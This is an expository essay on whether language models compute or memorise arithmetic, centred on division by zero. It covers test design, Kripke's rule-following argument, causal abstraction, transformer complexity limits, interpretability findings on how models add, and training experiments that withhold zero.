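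If a calculator differs from a parrot, it differs in what its rule applies to. The calculator checks the value of the divisor, however it arrived at that value, whereas a memorised association may apply only to the character "0" after a division sign. Both give the same result for 7 ÷ 0.

Division by zero has one advantage over ordinary sums as a test, because heuristics about last digits and rough sizes always give a number and so can't produce "undefined" on their own. A model that answers correctly must have something that overrides these heuristics, and a tester can try to find out what triggers it.

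### Harder tests

Disguised zeros such as 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 12) are the obvious way to do this. The counting argument also applies again when the numbers are larger. If a and b are ten-digit numbers and c is their product, 7 ÷ (a × b − c) gives another 8 × 10¹⁹ problems, all with a zero divisor and nearly all absent from any training text.

Each disguised zero also needs near misses beside it, like 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 11), to catch a model that calls every such bracket undefined. Larger numbers allow near misses that target particular heuristics:

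- 7 ÷ (37 × 43 − 1,591) is undefined.
- 7 ÷ (37 × 43 − 1,581) is 0.7, although the last digits of the product and the number subtracted still match.
- 7 ÷ (37 × 43 − 1,590) is 7, although the product and the number subtracted are almost the same size.

A model that compared only last digits would wrongly call 7 ÷ (37 × 43 − 1,581) undefined, and one that compared only rough sizes would make that mistake on both near misses. Giving credit for a group only if every answer in it is right removes the reward for always guessing "undefined". The tester should also specify whether the model may write out its working, since a chain of thought makes these problems easier.

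A tester can also change the convention, stipulating that x ÷ 0 = 0, as in Lean, and then asking for 7 ÷ (37 × 43 − 1,591) + 2. The answer is now 2, and a model that relies on a stored link between zero divisors and "undefined" will get it wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a related strategy for addition, checking whether models' answers stay the same when the numbers are reordered or represented by different symbols. But failure on such a test is hard to interpret, because a model might calculate well under the usual convention and be bad at setting it aside.

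A tester can also check whether the failure carries into later steps. The expression 0 × (7 ÷ 0) invites the answer 0, because zero times any number is zero. But 7 ÷ 0 isn't a number in ordinary arithmetic, so the whole expression has no value. JavaScript returns NaN for it, Python raises an exception and Lean returns 0, so the question has to specify the setting. The near miss here is a program that contains 7 / 0 in a branch that never runs:

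```python
if 2 > 3:
    print(7 / 0)
else:
    print(5)
```

This program prints 5. Someone who had learned only that "7 / 0" goes with errors would expect it to fail.

### Quus, and a real example of it

Suppose a model passed every one of these tests. A famous argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which he drew from Wittgenstein, implies that this would still not establish which rule the model was following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she says 125. A sceptic then suggests that, by "plus", she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

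x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If she wants to go on as before, why shouldn't she answer 5?

Kripke called the suggestion "absolutely wild" and thought that some fact about her ought to refute it, but the obvious candidates fail. Her past answers fit both operations. She may have learned a general instruction, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, but the sceptic can give "count" a deviant meaning too. Her disposition to answer with the sum doesn't help, because some numbers are too large for her to be disposed to add, and the sceptic can say that the operations differ only for those numbers. Kripke also rejected appeals to simplicity and to a machine that embodies addition.

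Nobody adds by quus, but people use rival versions of division every day. Ordinary division and Lean's division of fractions agree for every nonzero divisor and differ only at zero, where ordinary division gives no value and Lean's gives 0. Someone who had seen only nonzero divisors, even infinitely many of them, would have no example that distinguished the two. So a model's perfect record on nonzero divisors is no evidence about which answer it will give to 7 ÷ 0. The model has to get that answer from another source, as children and programmers do.

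Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to how researchers evaluate language models. They argue that success on a finite set of unfamiliar problems only adds to the finite list of cases that a deviant rule could also fit. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) states Kripke's conclusion in a general form, that any function that fits the observed examples can be a valid way to extend them.

Models can give correct sums even when their written working is wrong, as one of Barman and colleagues' experiments shows. They gave models an explicit procedure for column addition. Starting with the last digits, the model adds the two digits in a column and any carry, writes down the resulting digit and moves one column left. The models had to write out the state of the calculation after every step and then give the sum. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right, but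 its written working was also correct in only 24 of those. A single mistake in recording a state counted as a failure, so the model may have partly followed the procedure in some of the other 66. Still, most of its correct sums are poor evidence that it carried out the procedure.

Kripke's argument applies to people as well as language models. His sceptic grants every fact about a person's mind and behaviour, but denies that any of them makes it true that the person meant addition. If that shows that a model follows no rule, it shows the same of a mathematician. Kripke's own solution was that a community corrects its members' answers. Barman and colleagues reply that a model taking a test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgments. Posttraining makes this contrast less clear, since people do judge the model's answers there.

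Someone testing a model still faces a more modest problem, because several mechanisms may fit the results, some much more plausible than others. This is easier to resolve for a machine than for a person, because a researcher can inspect the machine's internals. For example, a device that computed quus would need some part that compared its inputs with 57.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues offer a precise account of what it is for a physical system or a network to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm has variables, and parts of the network must correspond to them. The correspondence also has to survive interference: altering a part of the network must have the effect that altering the matching variable would have in the algorithm. They write the condition as

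τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change a researcher makes to the network. The map ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm's variables, and τ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's terms. The equation requires that running the changed network and translating the result gives the same outcome as running the algorithm with the corresponding change.

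An algorithm for disguised zeros might calculate the value in the brackets, D, then answer "undefined" if D is 0 and divide by D otherwise. For 8 ÷ (3 × 4 − 10), D is 2 and the answer is 4. For 6 ÷ (5 × 2 − 6), D is 4 and the answer is 1.5. A researcher who thinks a certain part of the network holds D can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies the contents of that part from one run into another. If so, copying from the run on 6 ÷ (5 × 2 − 6) into the run on 8 ÷ (3 × 4 − 10) should make the network answer 2, because 8 ÷ 4 = 2. This answer would be hard to explain as a memorised reply, because it is wrong for both questions. Copying the same part from a run on 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 12) should produce "undefined".

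Researchers have used the method on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match. The algorithm they proposed checks each pair separately, then compares the two results. They found both results inside the network, but only after rotating its internal coordinates, because neither was stored in its own group of neurons.

As that rotation shows, the method's main weakness is that researchers are free to choose the translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, they matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for an English grammar task. The interventions succeeded 100 per cent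 of the time, evidently because of the translation. Restricting the translation to linear maps, such as rotations, removes the problem, but networks may store some information in ways that linear maps can't capture.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but hold that a good explanation should also predict what the network does on inputs the researchers did not use to find the translation. This is harder than fitting a translation to the inputs they did use. For division, a location for D found with small brackets should also work with large ones, and with divisors written in words. The number of interventions is still finite, so a determined sceptic of Kripke's kind could keep proposing deviant hypotheses, but these would have to become very contrived.

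### What fits into a fixed number of layers

A transformer can divide numbers of arbitrary length in a single forward pass, or at least no one has proven that it can't. Its fixed number of layers seems like an obstacle because long division needs more steps for longer numbers, and each step depends on the remainder from the one before.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) places the problems transformers can solve in a class called TC⁰. This class is defined by circuits of threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three 1s" outputs 0 on the input 110011, which has four. A problem is in TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Constant depth means that the longest path from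 input to output stays the same length however long the input is. A transformer closely resembles these circuits because a longer text requires more parallel work but no extra layers.

The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and that the transformer's subnetworks need only modest memory. The resulting circuits are also uniform, meaning that one small program can generate the circuit for every input length. Earlier proofs assumed infinite precision to show that transformers can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal consider logarithmic precision more realistic, because actual models use 16 or 32 bits per number.

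Complexity theorists generally expect TC⁰ to be smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time. If it is, no transformer confined to TC⁰ can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. This limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so it does not determine whether a transformer can solve any particular short system.

Hesse, Allender and Barrington (2014), in *Corrigendum to "Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication"*, restate their 2002 theorem that integer division lies in TC⁰, under an even stricter uniformity requirement. The correction withdraws part of a corollary but leaves the theorem intact. So division can be done without the long chain of remainders, and the TC⁰ limit gives no reason to think that it is beyond a single forward pass.

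Checking whether a divisor is zero is far easier than dividing. A whole number in binary is zero exactly when none of its digits is 1, and a single threshold gate can test for that. If the divisor is itself an expression, as in 7 ÷ (a × b − c), the circuit must multiply and subtract before applying the same gate, which is still within TC⁰. Expressions with unlimited nesting of brackets may fall outside TC⁰.

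An upper limit on what transformers can compute doesn't show that they can compute everything within it. Merrill and Sabharwal provide part of the missing proof by constructing a transformer that can execute any TC⁰ circuit included in its input, so it would divide if given a circuit for division. A chatbot, however, receives only the characters "7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 12)" and must already have the procedure in its weights.

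When dividing by zero, the old mechanical calculators kept subtracting zero indefinitely. A transformer's forward pass cannot fail this way because it stops after the last layer and always yields probabilities for the next token. Like the RISC-V circuit that returns all 1s, it produces an output for 7 ÷ 0 whether or not training has prepared it for the case.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof does not cover a model that writes a chain of thought, because such a model reads its own earlier output. It can spend one or more passes on each step of a long division and write down the remainder before going on, so the number of steps can grow with the number of digits. But each step is another chance of error. When Barman and colleagues increased the length of their supplied addition procedure from 5 steps to 35, Qwen3-32B's share of correct sums fell from 90 to 39 per cent, and that of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct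 fell from 82 per cent to zero. If each step failed independently at the rate implied by the 5-step results, the models should have scored about 48 and 25 per cent. Qwen's decline is therefore fairly close to that of an adder that makes occasional random errors, while Llama's is much steeper.

### Why possible does not mean learned

The theorems concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. Training reaches one setting through many small changes that reduce prediction error, and it may never come near a setting that divides. Barman and colleagues make this point about the proofs that transformers are universal computers. Those proofs show that someone could program a transformer to follow a rule, but not whether a transformer would learn to follow it.

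Training to reduce prediction error also does little to favor a thorough treatment of zero. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 plain divisions by zero and a single disguised one, each followed by "undefined". Raising the probability of that word from 0.01 to 0.9 reduces the error by 4.5 each time. A rule about the characters "÷ 0" therefore reduces the total error by 4,500, and working out the disguised divisor reduces it by only 4.5 more. The proportions are invented, but disguised zeros are surely rarer than plain ones.

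A model might still need to learn little extra to do the calculation. Bracketed expressions such as (3 × 4 − 12) appear in many exercises that have nothing to do with division by zero. A model that has learned to evaluate them there would only have to connect the resulting zero to the rule, which it has also learned, that division by zero is undefined.

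## What happens inside a model when it does arithmetic

Anyone who runs an open language model can record every number it computes between reading "36 + 59 =" and writing "95", but nothing indicates what each number represents. According to Anthropic, even Claude's developers can't identify its methods just by looking at such numbers. Researchers therefore propose a mechanism, use it to predict something about the model's internal state, and test that prediction. Most of this work is on adding small whole numbers.

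### Probes and interventions

The tests often begin with a probe, a simple classifier trained to guess the answer from the model's internal state. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) probed Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, on problems such as 226 − 68. They recorded its internal state after each layer and at each token, and trained the classifier to choose the answer from the whole numbers 0 to 999. On problems held back from its training, the classifier did well only at the "=" sign, the last token before the answer, and only from layer 16 onwards.

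A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the model's internal activations, most often by activation patching. They might copy the output of one part from a run on 21 + 17 into a run on 226 − 68, then measure how much the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises. If neither changes much, the part probably doesn't matter for these problems. Researchers can also knock out a part by setting its output to zero or to its average over many problems. A good experiment repeats the procedure on randomly chosen parts for comparison, since damage anywhere might spoil the answer.

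Patching showed that in Llama 3 8B, a few attention operations copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" sign, and blocks of neurons in the second half of the model turn them into an answer. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the state at one token. It then adds a fixed pattern to that state, more strongly when the activation is higher. This pattern can make some answers more likely and others less likely. Most studies agree on this outline but differ on what the neurons compute.

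### Numbers as positions on circles

Addition on a clock face starts again after twelve, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers trained only on this kind of addition turn each number into an angle and combine the angles. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found related wave patterns in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after it had extra training on addition.

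Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in three models with ordinary training on text: GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion weights. They proposed that each model places a number a on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the position of a is

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

The model represents each number by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line. Numbers that differ by a circle's period share a position on that circle, while the position on the line represents the number's overall size. This gives nine coordinates, two for each circle and one for the line.

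Adding two numbers means adding their angles. If x and y are the angles for a and b, the position of the sum follows from two school formulas:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 36 + 59, the four circles give:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
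| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

On the circle with period 10, for instance, 36 sits at about (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 at (0.81, −0.59). For their sum, the formulas give (−1, 0), which is the position of every number ending in 5. The circle with period 100 would be enough to find 95, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10, so a small error could produce 94 or 96. The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195, which have the same position on both circles.

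To test whether GPT-J uses these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the nine coordinates to the model's internal states. They then gave the model a sum and replaced its state for the first number with a reconstruction of a different number, built from the coordinates alone. At the best layer, the reconstruction moved the model towards the new answer 86 per cent as strongly as the different number's real state did. A reconstruction from polynomial curves had 37 per cent of the real state's effect. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting the circles, the effect disappeared, so the result doesn't come just from having nine adjustable coordinates.

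They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mainly in layers 9 to 14, copies the codes for both numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

Some of the most persuasive evidence for this code comes from GPT-J's mistakes. It got 19.5 per cent of sums wrong when adding numbers below 100. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7 per cent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were exactly 10 too high. Numbers 10 apart share a position on three of the four circles, so a model using this code could easily confuse them. A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but sums that needed a carry were not significantly more common among those errors.

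Kantamneni and Tegmark showed the codes for a and b going in and the code for the sum coming out, but could not find the step in between, where the cosines and sines are multiplied. Some small transformers reach the same position by a different procedure, which researchers have named "Pizza" to go with "Clock". The code for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

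The circular codes are widespread. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the initial number codes of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest wave frequencies were the same in all eight. Probes designed around waves could also read numbers in ordinary sentences with over 90 per cent accuracy in most of the layers and models tested. This establishes how models store numbers, but they could still add them in different ways.

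The circles explain less about division. When Kantamneni and Tegmark asked GPT-J to divide numbers below 100 by 5 and drop the remainder, it got 97.8 per cent of problems right, but the circular reconstruction did no better than the polynomial one. Zero also has no special place in the code. 0 and 10 fall on the same point of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so a model that relied only on those circles could not distinguish 7 ÷ 0 from 7 ÷ 10.

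### Neurons with partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues came to a different conclusion after examining individual neurons. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for Llama 3 8B's later layers to do arithmetic. They plotted each of these neurons' activation for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, and many of the plots showed a simple rule. One neuron, for instance, was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range.

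A few such rules can single out an answer. Suppose one neuron raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, a second raises that of results ending in 8, and a third raises that of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. The model's real neurons are more numerous and less tidy. Each one slightly raises the probability of many answers, and the model gives the correct answer if their combined effect makes it the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

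The researchers classified 91 per cent of the important neurons as heuristics of some kind, but their test was generous. A neuron passed if its supposed rule covered at least 60 per cent of the problems that activated it most, and the researchers had drawn up the list of possible rules after looking at neurons. They acknowledge that the categories reflect what people find easy to recognise.

Their interventions are stronger evidence. Knocking out all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on problems the heuristic applied to, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems, which is expected if several heuristics support each answer. When the researchers instead knocked out neurons from many of the heuristics that applied to a given problem, accuracy fell much further than when they knocked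 out the same number of other heuristic neurons.

On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause its mistakes. But in total, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong.

The study also tested division with the remainder dropped, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Llama 3 8B got 92 per cent of these problems right, the larger Llama 3 70B got 73 per cent, Pythia 6.9B got 75 per cent and GPT-J got 64 per cent. The scores for Pythia and GPT-J overstate their ability to divide. Half of the problems had the answer 0, because the divisor was larger than the number being divided, so a model that always answered "0" would score about 50 per cent. On addition, GPT-J scored only 23 per cent.

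Some division neurons followed clear rules. One was active for results from 4 to 6 and favoured the answer 5, and another responded to small divisors, roughly from 0 to 10. Others favoured a seemingly unrelated mix of results, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8, and the researchers needed a separate category for these, which they used only for division.

In subtraction, one neuron was active when the two numbers were the same, and it favoured the answer 0. Such a neuron could help a model get 0 for the divisor in 7 ÷ (12 − 12) without borrowing or counting down. Another mechanism would still have to connect that zero divisor to the word "undefined".

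### Two paths for 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Together they look like a small, well-organised set of heuristics. Anthropic's researchers found the paths with a tool that splits the model's internal state into recognisable components and traces how they affect one another. Components for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to one for "the sum is about 92", while components for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to one for "the sum ends in 5".

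In the last-digit path, the model has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as most people have. It also uses this memorised sum when no addition is written out. The same component was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 belongs to 1995, and finding the last digit again means adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the component for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which a memory of the text "36 + 59 = 95" couldn't explain.

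Claude can also use an intermediate result without writing it down. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it answered 27 without first writing 9. The components for 4 + 5 normally push the model towards answering "9", but other components detect the remaining multiplication and direct the 9 into it. A model would need something similar to answer 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 12) in a single forward pass, because the divisor's value, zero, is also an intermediate result.

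Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 matches neither path. The researchers also traced the answer "95" in the conversation where Claude gave that explanation and found the same two paths, so it had not used the column method there either.

### Separate digits and the last token

In school addition, each column gives one digit of the answer. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar separation inside models, including those that write a three-digit number as a single token (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025). They looked for neurons whose activation depended on the digits in one column, and sorted them into groups for units, tens and hundreds.

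The model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231, and 773 to 261 + 512. When the researchers then copied the units group's activations from the second problem into the first, the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. Since 573 is the answer to neither problem, the model can't have retrieved it from a stored list of sums.

The swap often failed, however. In Llama 3 8B, it produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. The groups were also large, together containing about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B. The main experiments used only problems without a carry, in which the columns don't affect one another anyway. Baeumel and colleagues report that additions with carries use the same mechanisms.

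The timing of the calculation is easier to establish. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (*All for One*, 2025) removed as much communication between tokens from Llama 3 8B as they could while keeping it accurate. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the state at each token with its average over problems that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. For the next two layers, they let information pass from the other tokens to the last one. In the remaining layers, the last token received nothing more from the others. The model still solved 99.5 per cent of the three-number additions it solved when intact.

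Llama 3 8B can solve 42 + 20 − 15 by collecting all three numbers at the last token and doing the whole calculation there, in about half its layers. It evidently doesn't need to work out 42 + 20 as soon as it reads the 20. If it handled 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 12) in the same way, those layers would have to multiply, subtract and recognise the zero. But Mamidanna and colleagues tested three-number problems only with addition and subtraction, and their stripped-down model was less reliable on division and multiplication, where it kept 89 per cent and 71 per cent of the intact model's correct answers.

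In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) also found that the answer appears late. They converted the internal state after each layer of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers, into the token it would produce if the calculation stopped there. Number tokens became more likely from about layer 9. The correct answer appeared only around layers 35 to 40 for sums with larger numbers, but could appear as early as layer 26 for sums below 100.

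They suggest that the model treats addition like a function, taking one number as input and using it to transform the other. Their main reason is that only one of the two numbers showed up in 64 per cent of cases when they decoded the attention layers. This is weak support, because the other number may have been in a form the decoding could not reveal. GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12 per cent of three-number problems right, while Llama 3 8B got over 99 per cent of its three-number additions right, so a finding about one model may not apply to the other.

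### Symbols, words and code

A sum can be written as "7 + 5", as a story about apples or as a line of Python. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, use the same neurons for all three formats. They identified the most important neurons for each format separately, then selected those that all three formats shared. Disabling these shared neurons made the models much worse at arithmetic in every format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

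The researchers then looked for problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions written in symbols, and 80 to 85 per cent of multiplications. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90 per cent of failures. Activations from Python code gave more variable results, which worsened as the researchers copied activations from more neurons.

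Naganna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is largely independent of format. The repairs don't quite establish this, because the copied neurons are in the layers where the answer forms. The researchers may have transferred a finished answer rather than a way of calculating it. When they classified the shared neurons by heuristic, an average of only 31 per cent fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, and only 25 per cent did for division. The formats also differ in how the numbers reach those neurons. The researchers report that the stripped-down route through the last token fails on word problems and code.

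### Do the accounts conflict?

Some of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 10 is active for all numbers with a certain last digit, so on a plot it looks like a heuristic for that digit. A neuron that uses the circle with period 100 can look like a heuristic for a range. Claude's two paths, one for the last digit and one for the rough size, fit either description. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use wave patterns, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

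Kantamneni and Tegmark say the neurons carry out a single procedure, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules. Both studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The range of numbers may matter more. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of additions right in the first study, which used numbers below 100, and 23 per cent in the second, which used numbers up to 300. The prompts also differed, and the first study added an instruction because the models did much worse without one. But GPT-J's number codes also change abruptly at 100, so a procedure that works for two-digit numbers may not extend to longer ones.

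For two-digit addition in GPT-J, the errors of exactly 10 and the success of the nine-coordinate reconstruction favour a common procedure, although nobody has found the rotation itself. Researchers have found no comparable procedure for multiplication and division, and heuristics remain the better description. The digit groups are compatible with either a common procedure or heuristics. Baeumel and colleagues present them as evidence of something more structured than heuristics, but the swaps show only which digit a group controls, not how it arrives at that digit.

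Whether a set of heuristics counts as computation depends on how the word is defined, but it is certainly more than lookup, because the model works out its answer from the numbers it reads. Correct answers alone would not show this, since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, few enough for a model to store. The evidence comes from inside the model, where the same neurons contribute to thousands of different problems, and changing them can produce predictable answers that belong to none of the original problems.

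This does not show that the model has an algorithm for addition. Nikankin and colleagues place their models between memorisation and a robust algorithm, which seems right. An engineer with a slide rule also gets approximate results over a limited range, and few people would deny that the engineer is computing.

### No study tested a zero divisor

None of these experiments examined how a model answers a division by zero:

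| Study | Models | Operations | Zero divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | mainly addition | none, since the only division was by 5 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | all four | not mentioned |
| Baeumel and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | addition, subtraction | no division |
| Mamidanna and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B | all four | ruled out, since every answer had to be a whole number |
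| Baeumel and colleagues (2026) | GPT-2 XL, GPT-NeoX-20B | addition, subtraction | no division |
| Naganna and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | all four | ruled out, since every answer had to be a single number |

Anthropic's analysis of 36 + 59 was also about addition. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest with a published size has 70 billion weights.

Nikankin and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 300 but kept only problems whose correct result was a single number token, which excludes 7 ÷ 0. Divisions by zero may still have entered the average activations they used to knock out parts of the model, which they describe computing over all pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. If taken literally, that includes 301 divisions by zero among 90,601 divisions, or about a third of one per cent. Those averages wouldn't show how the model answers divisions by zero.

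Researchers would also have to add "undefined" to a probe's possible outputs. A probe whose only outputs are the numbers from 0 to 999 has to assign one of them to 7 ÷ 0, even if the model's internal state clearly indicates that there is no answer. Researchers could then disable the neurons that a model needs for 8 ÷ 2 and ask it for 7 ÷ 0. If it still answered "undefined", it would probably be handling the zero separately from ordinary division, as a calculator does with its special-case check.

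## Training experiments that control what the model has seen, including zero

Probably nobody can list every sum in a chatbot's training text, so any correct answer might be repeated from that text. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a model on problems they generated themselves. If they leave 4 + 9 − 5 out of the training problems and the model still answers 8, it can't be repeating an answer from its training data. They can also leave out every problem that contains a certain number, to test whether the model's method works on a number it has never calculated with.

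### A model that has never added zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models on 10,000 problems that add or subtract two to four single digits, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. They reserved problems with a zero among the numbers on the left, or with zero as the whole answer, for the test set. The character 0 still appeared in training as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20. Each digit was a separate token, and 0 made up 2.5 per cent of the tokens that the models learned to predict.

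The smaller model had 800,000 weights, and the larger had 124 million, the size of GPT-2. The researchers trained some versions of the larger model on English web pages before training them on arithmetic. To keep these versions from learning arithmetic from the pages, they turned most numerals into words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent", and discarded any text that still contained mathematical symbols. This left about 45 per cent of the documents. For comparison, they trained another version on unfiltered pages.

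Training ran for 50,000 steps of 64 problems each, or 320 passes through the whole set. The models learned to solve new problems without zeros, but none generalised to problems with zeros. Training the models on English text first made no difference, whether or not the researchers had filtered it.

A person could probably have worked out zero from the same material. A problem like 5 + 3 − 3 = 5 shows that 3 − 3 adds nothing, and the sequence 9, 10, 11 suggests that 0 is the digit for "no units". But training did not reward a model for connecting the two. In these problems a 0 in an answer is always the last digit, so after reading one, a model only had to predict the end of the answer.

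In one run, when the correct answer was 0, the model's most common mistake was to write −1. When 0 was one of the numbers to be added or subtracted, 41 per cent of the mistakes were consistent with reading the 0 as a 4, which turns 2 + 6 + 0 into 12, and another 35 per cent with reading it as a 5. The model seems to have treated the unfamiliar symbol as an average digit.

Zeng and colleagues then included between 1 and 1,024 problems with zeros in the training set. With 64 of them, less than 1 per cent of the set, the larger model that had learned English from filtered text got over 60 per cent of the test problems right. With 1,024, it got over 90 per cent. A model of the same size that had not learned English improved more slowly. On average, the model with English needed 48.5 per cent fewer examples to reach the same accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 41 to 56 per cent). The researchers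 don't know what carried over from the English text, but one possibility they raise is the concept of "nothing".

Zero is difficult partly because it is at one end of the range of digits. When Zeng and colleagues held out each of the other digits in turn, the models did best with 4, 5 and 6 and worst with 0 and 9, followed by 1. In base 8, which has only the digits 0 to 7, the hardest were 0 and 7. The paper's introduction states that models have no trouble with held-out digits other than 0, which is hard to reconcile with the result for 9. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model estimates an unfamiliar digit's value from digits with similar internal codes, and that middle digits have more such neighbours. The estimate is often slightly off. In the run with 5 held out, 80 per cent of the mistakes on problems containing a 5 were consistent with the model treating it as 6.

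Two open models with a billion weights each, Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1B, also failed. Because their original training had included text about zero, the researchers gave them new tokens for all the digits and signs and trained them on the problems without zeros. This was a severe test, because anything the models had learned about zero was attached to the old "0" and the word "zero", and nothing indicated that the new symbol meant the same.

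The study covers addition and subtraction, not division, but it supports the conclusion that practice with other numbers is unlikely to teach a model what to do with zero in 7 ÷ 0. The quus argument also suggests this. A chatbot has presumably read far more than 64 statements about division by zero, so it may answer 7 ÷ 0 correctly despite these failures. If it does, the failures are a reason to think it learned the answer from those statements.

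### Memorising first and generalising later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a network on division in a form of arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. Here x ÷ y is the whole number c between 0 and 96 for which y × c leaves the remainder x, so the network never has to handle fractions. With 7 in place of 97, 3 ÷ 5 = 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 and 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

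The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 divisions. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of them. Within 1,000 steps it answered nearly all of the training problems correctly, but it did no better than chance on the other half and barely improved there until step 100,000. By about a million steps, it got nearly all of the unseen divisions right. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking", and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces it with addition.

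The same network, trained on the same data, first memorised answers and later learned a more general method. Anyone who tested it at step 10,000 would have concluded that it could only memorise. For addition of this kind, the general method can be the rotation of angles that researchers later found inside small transformers.

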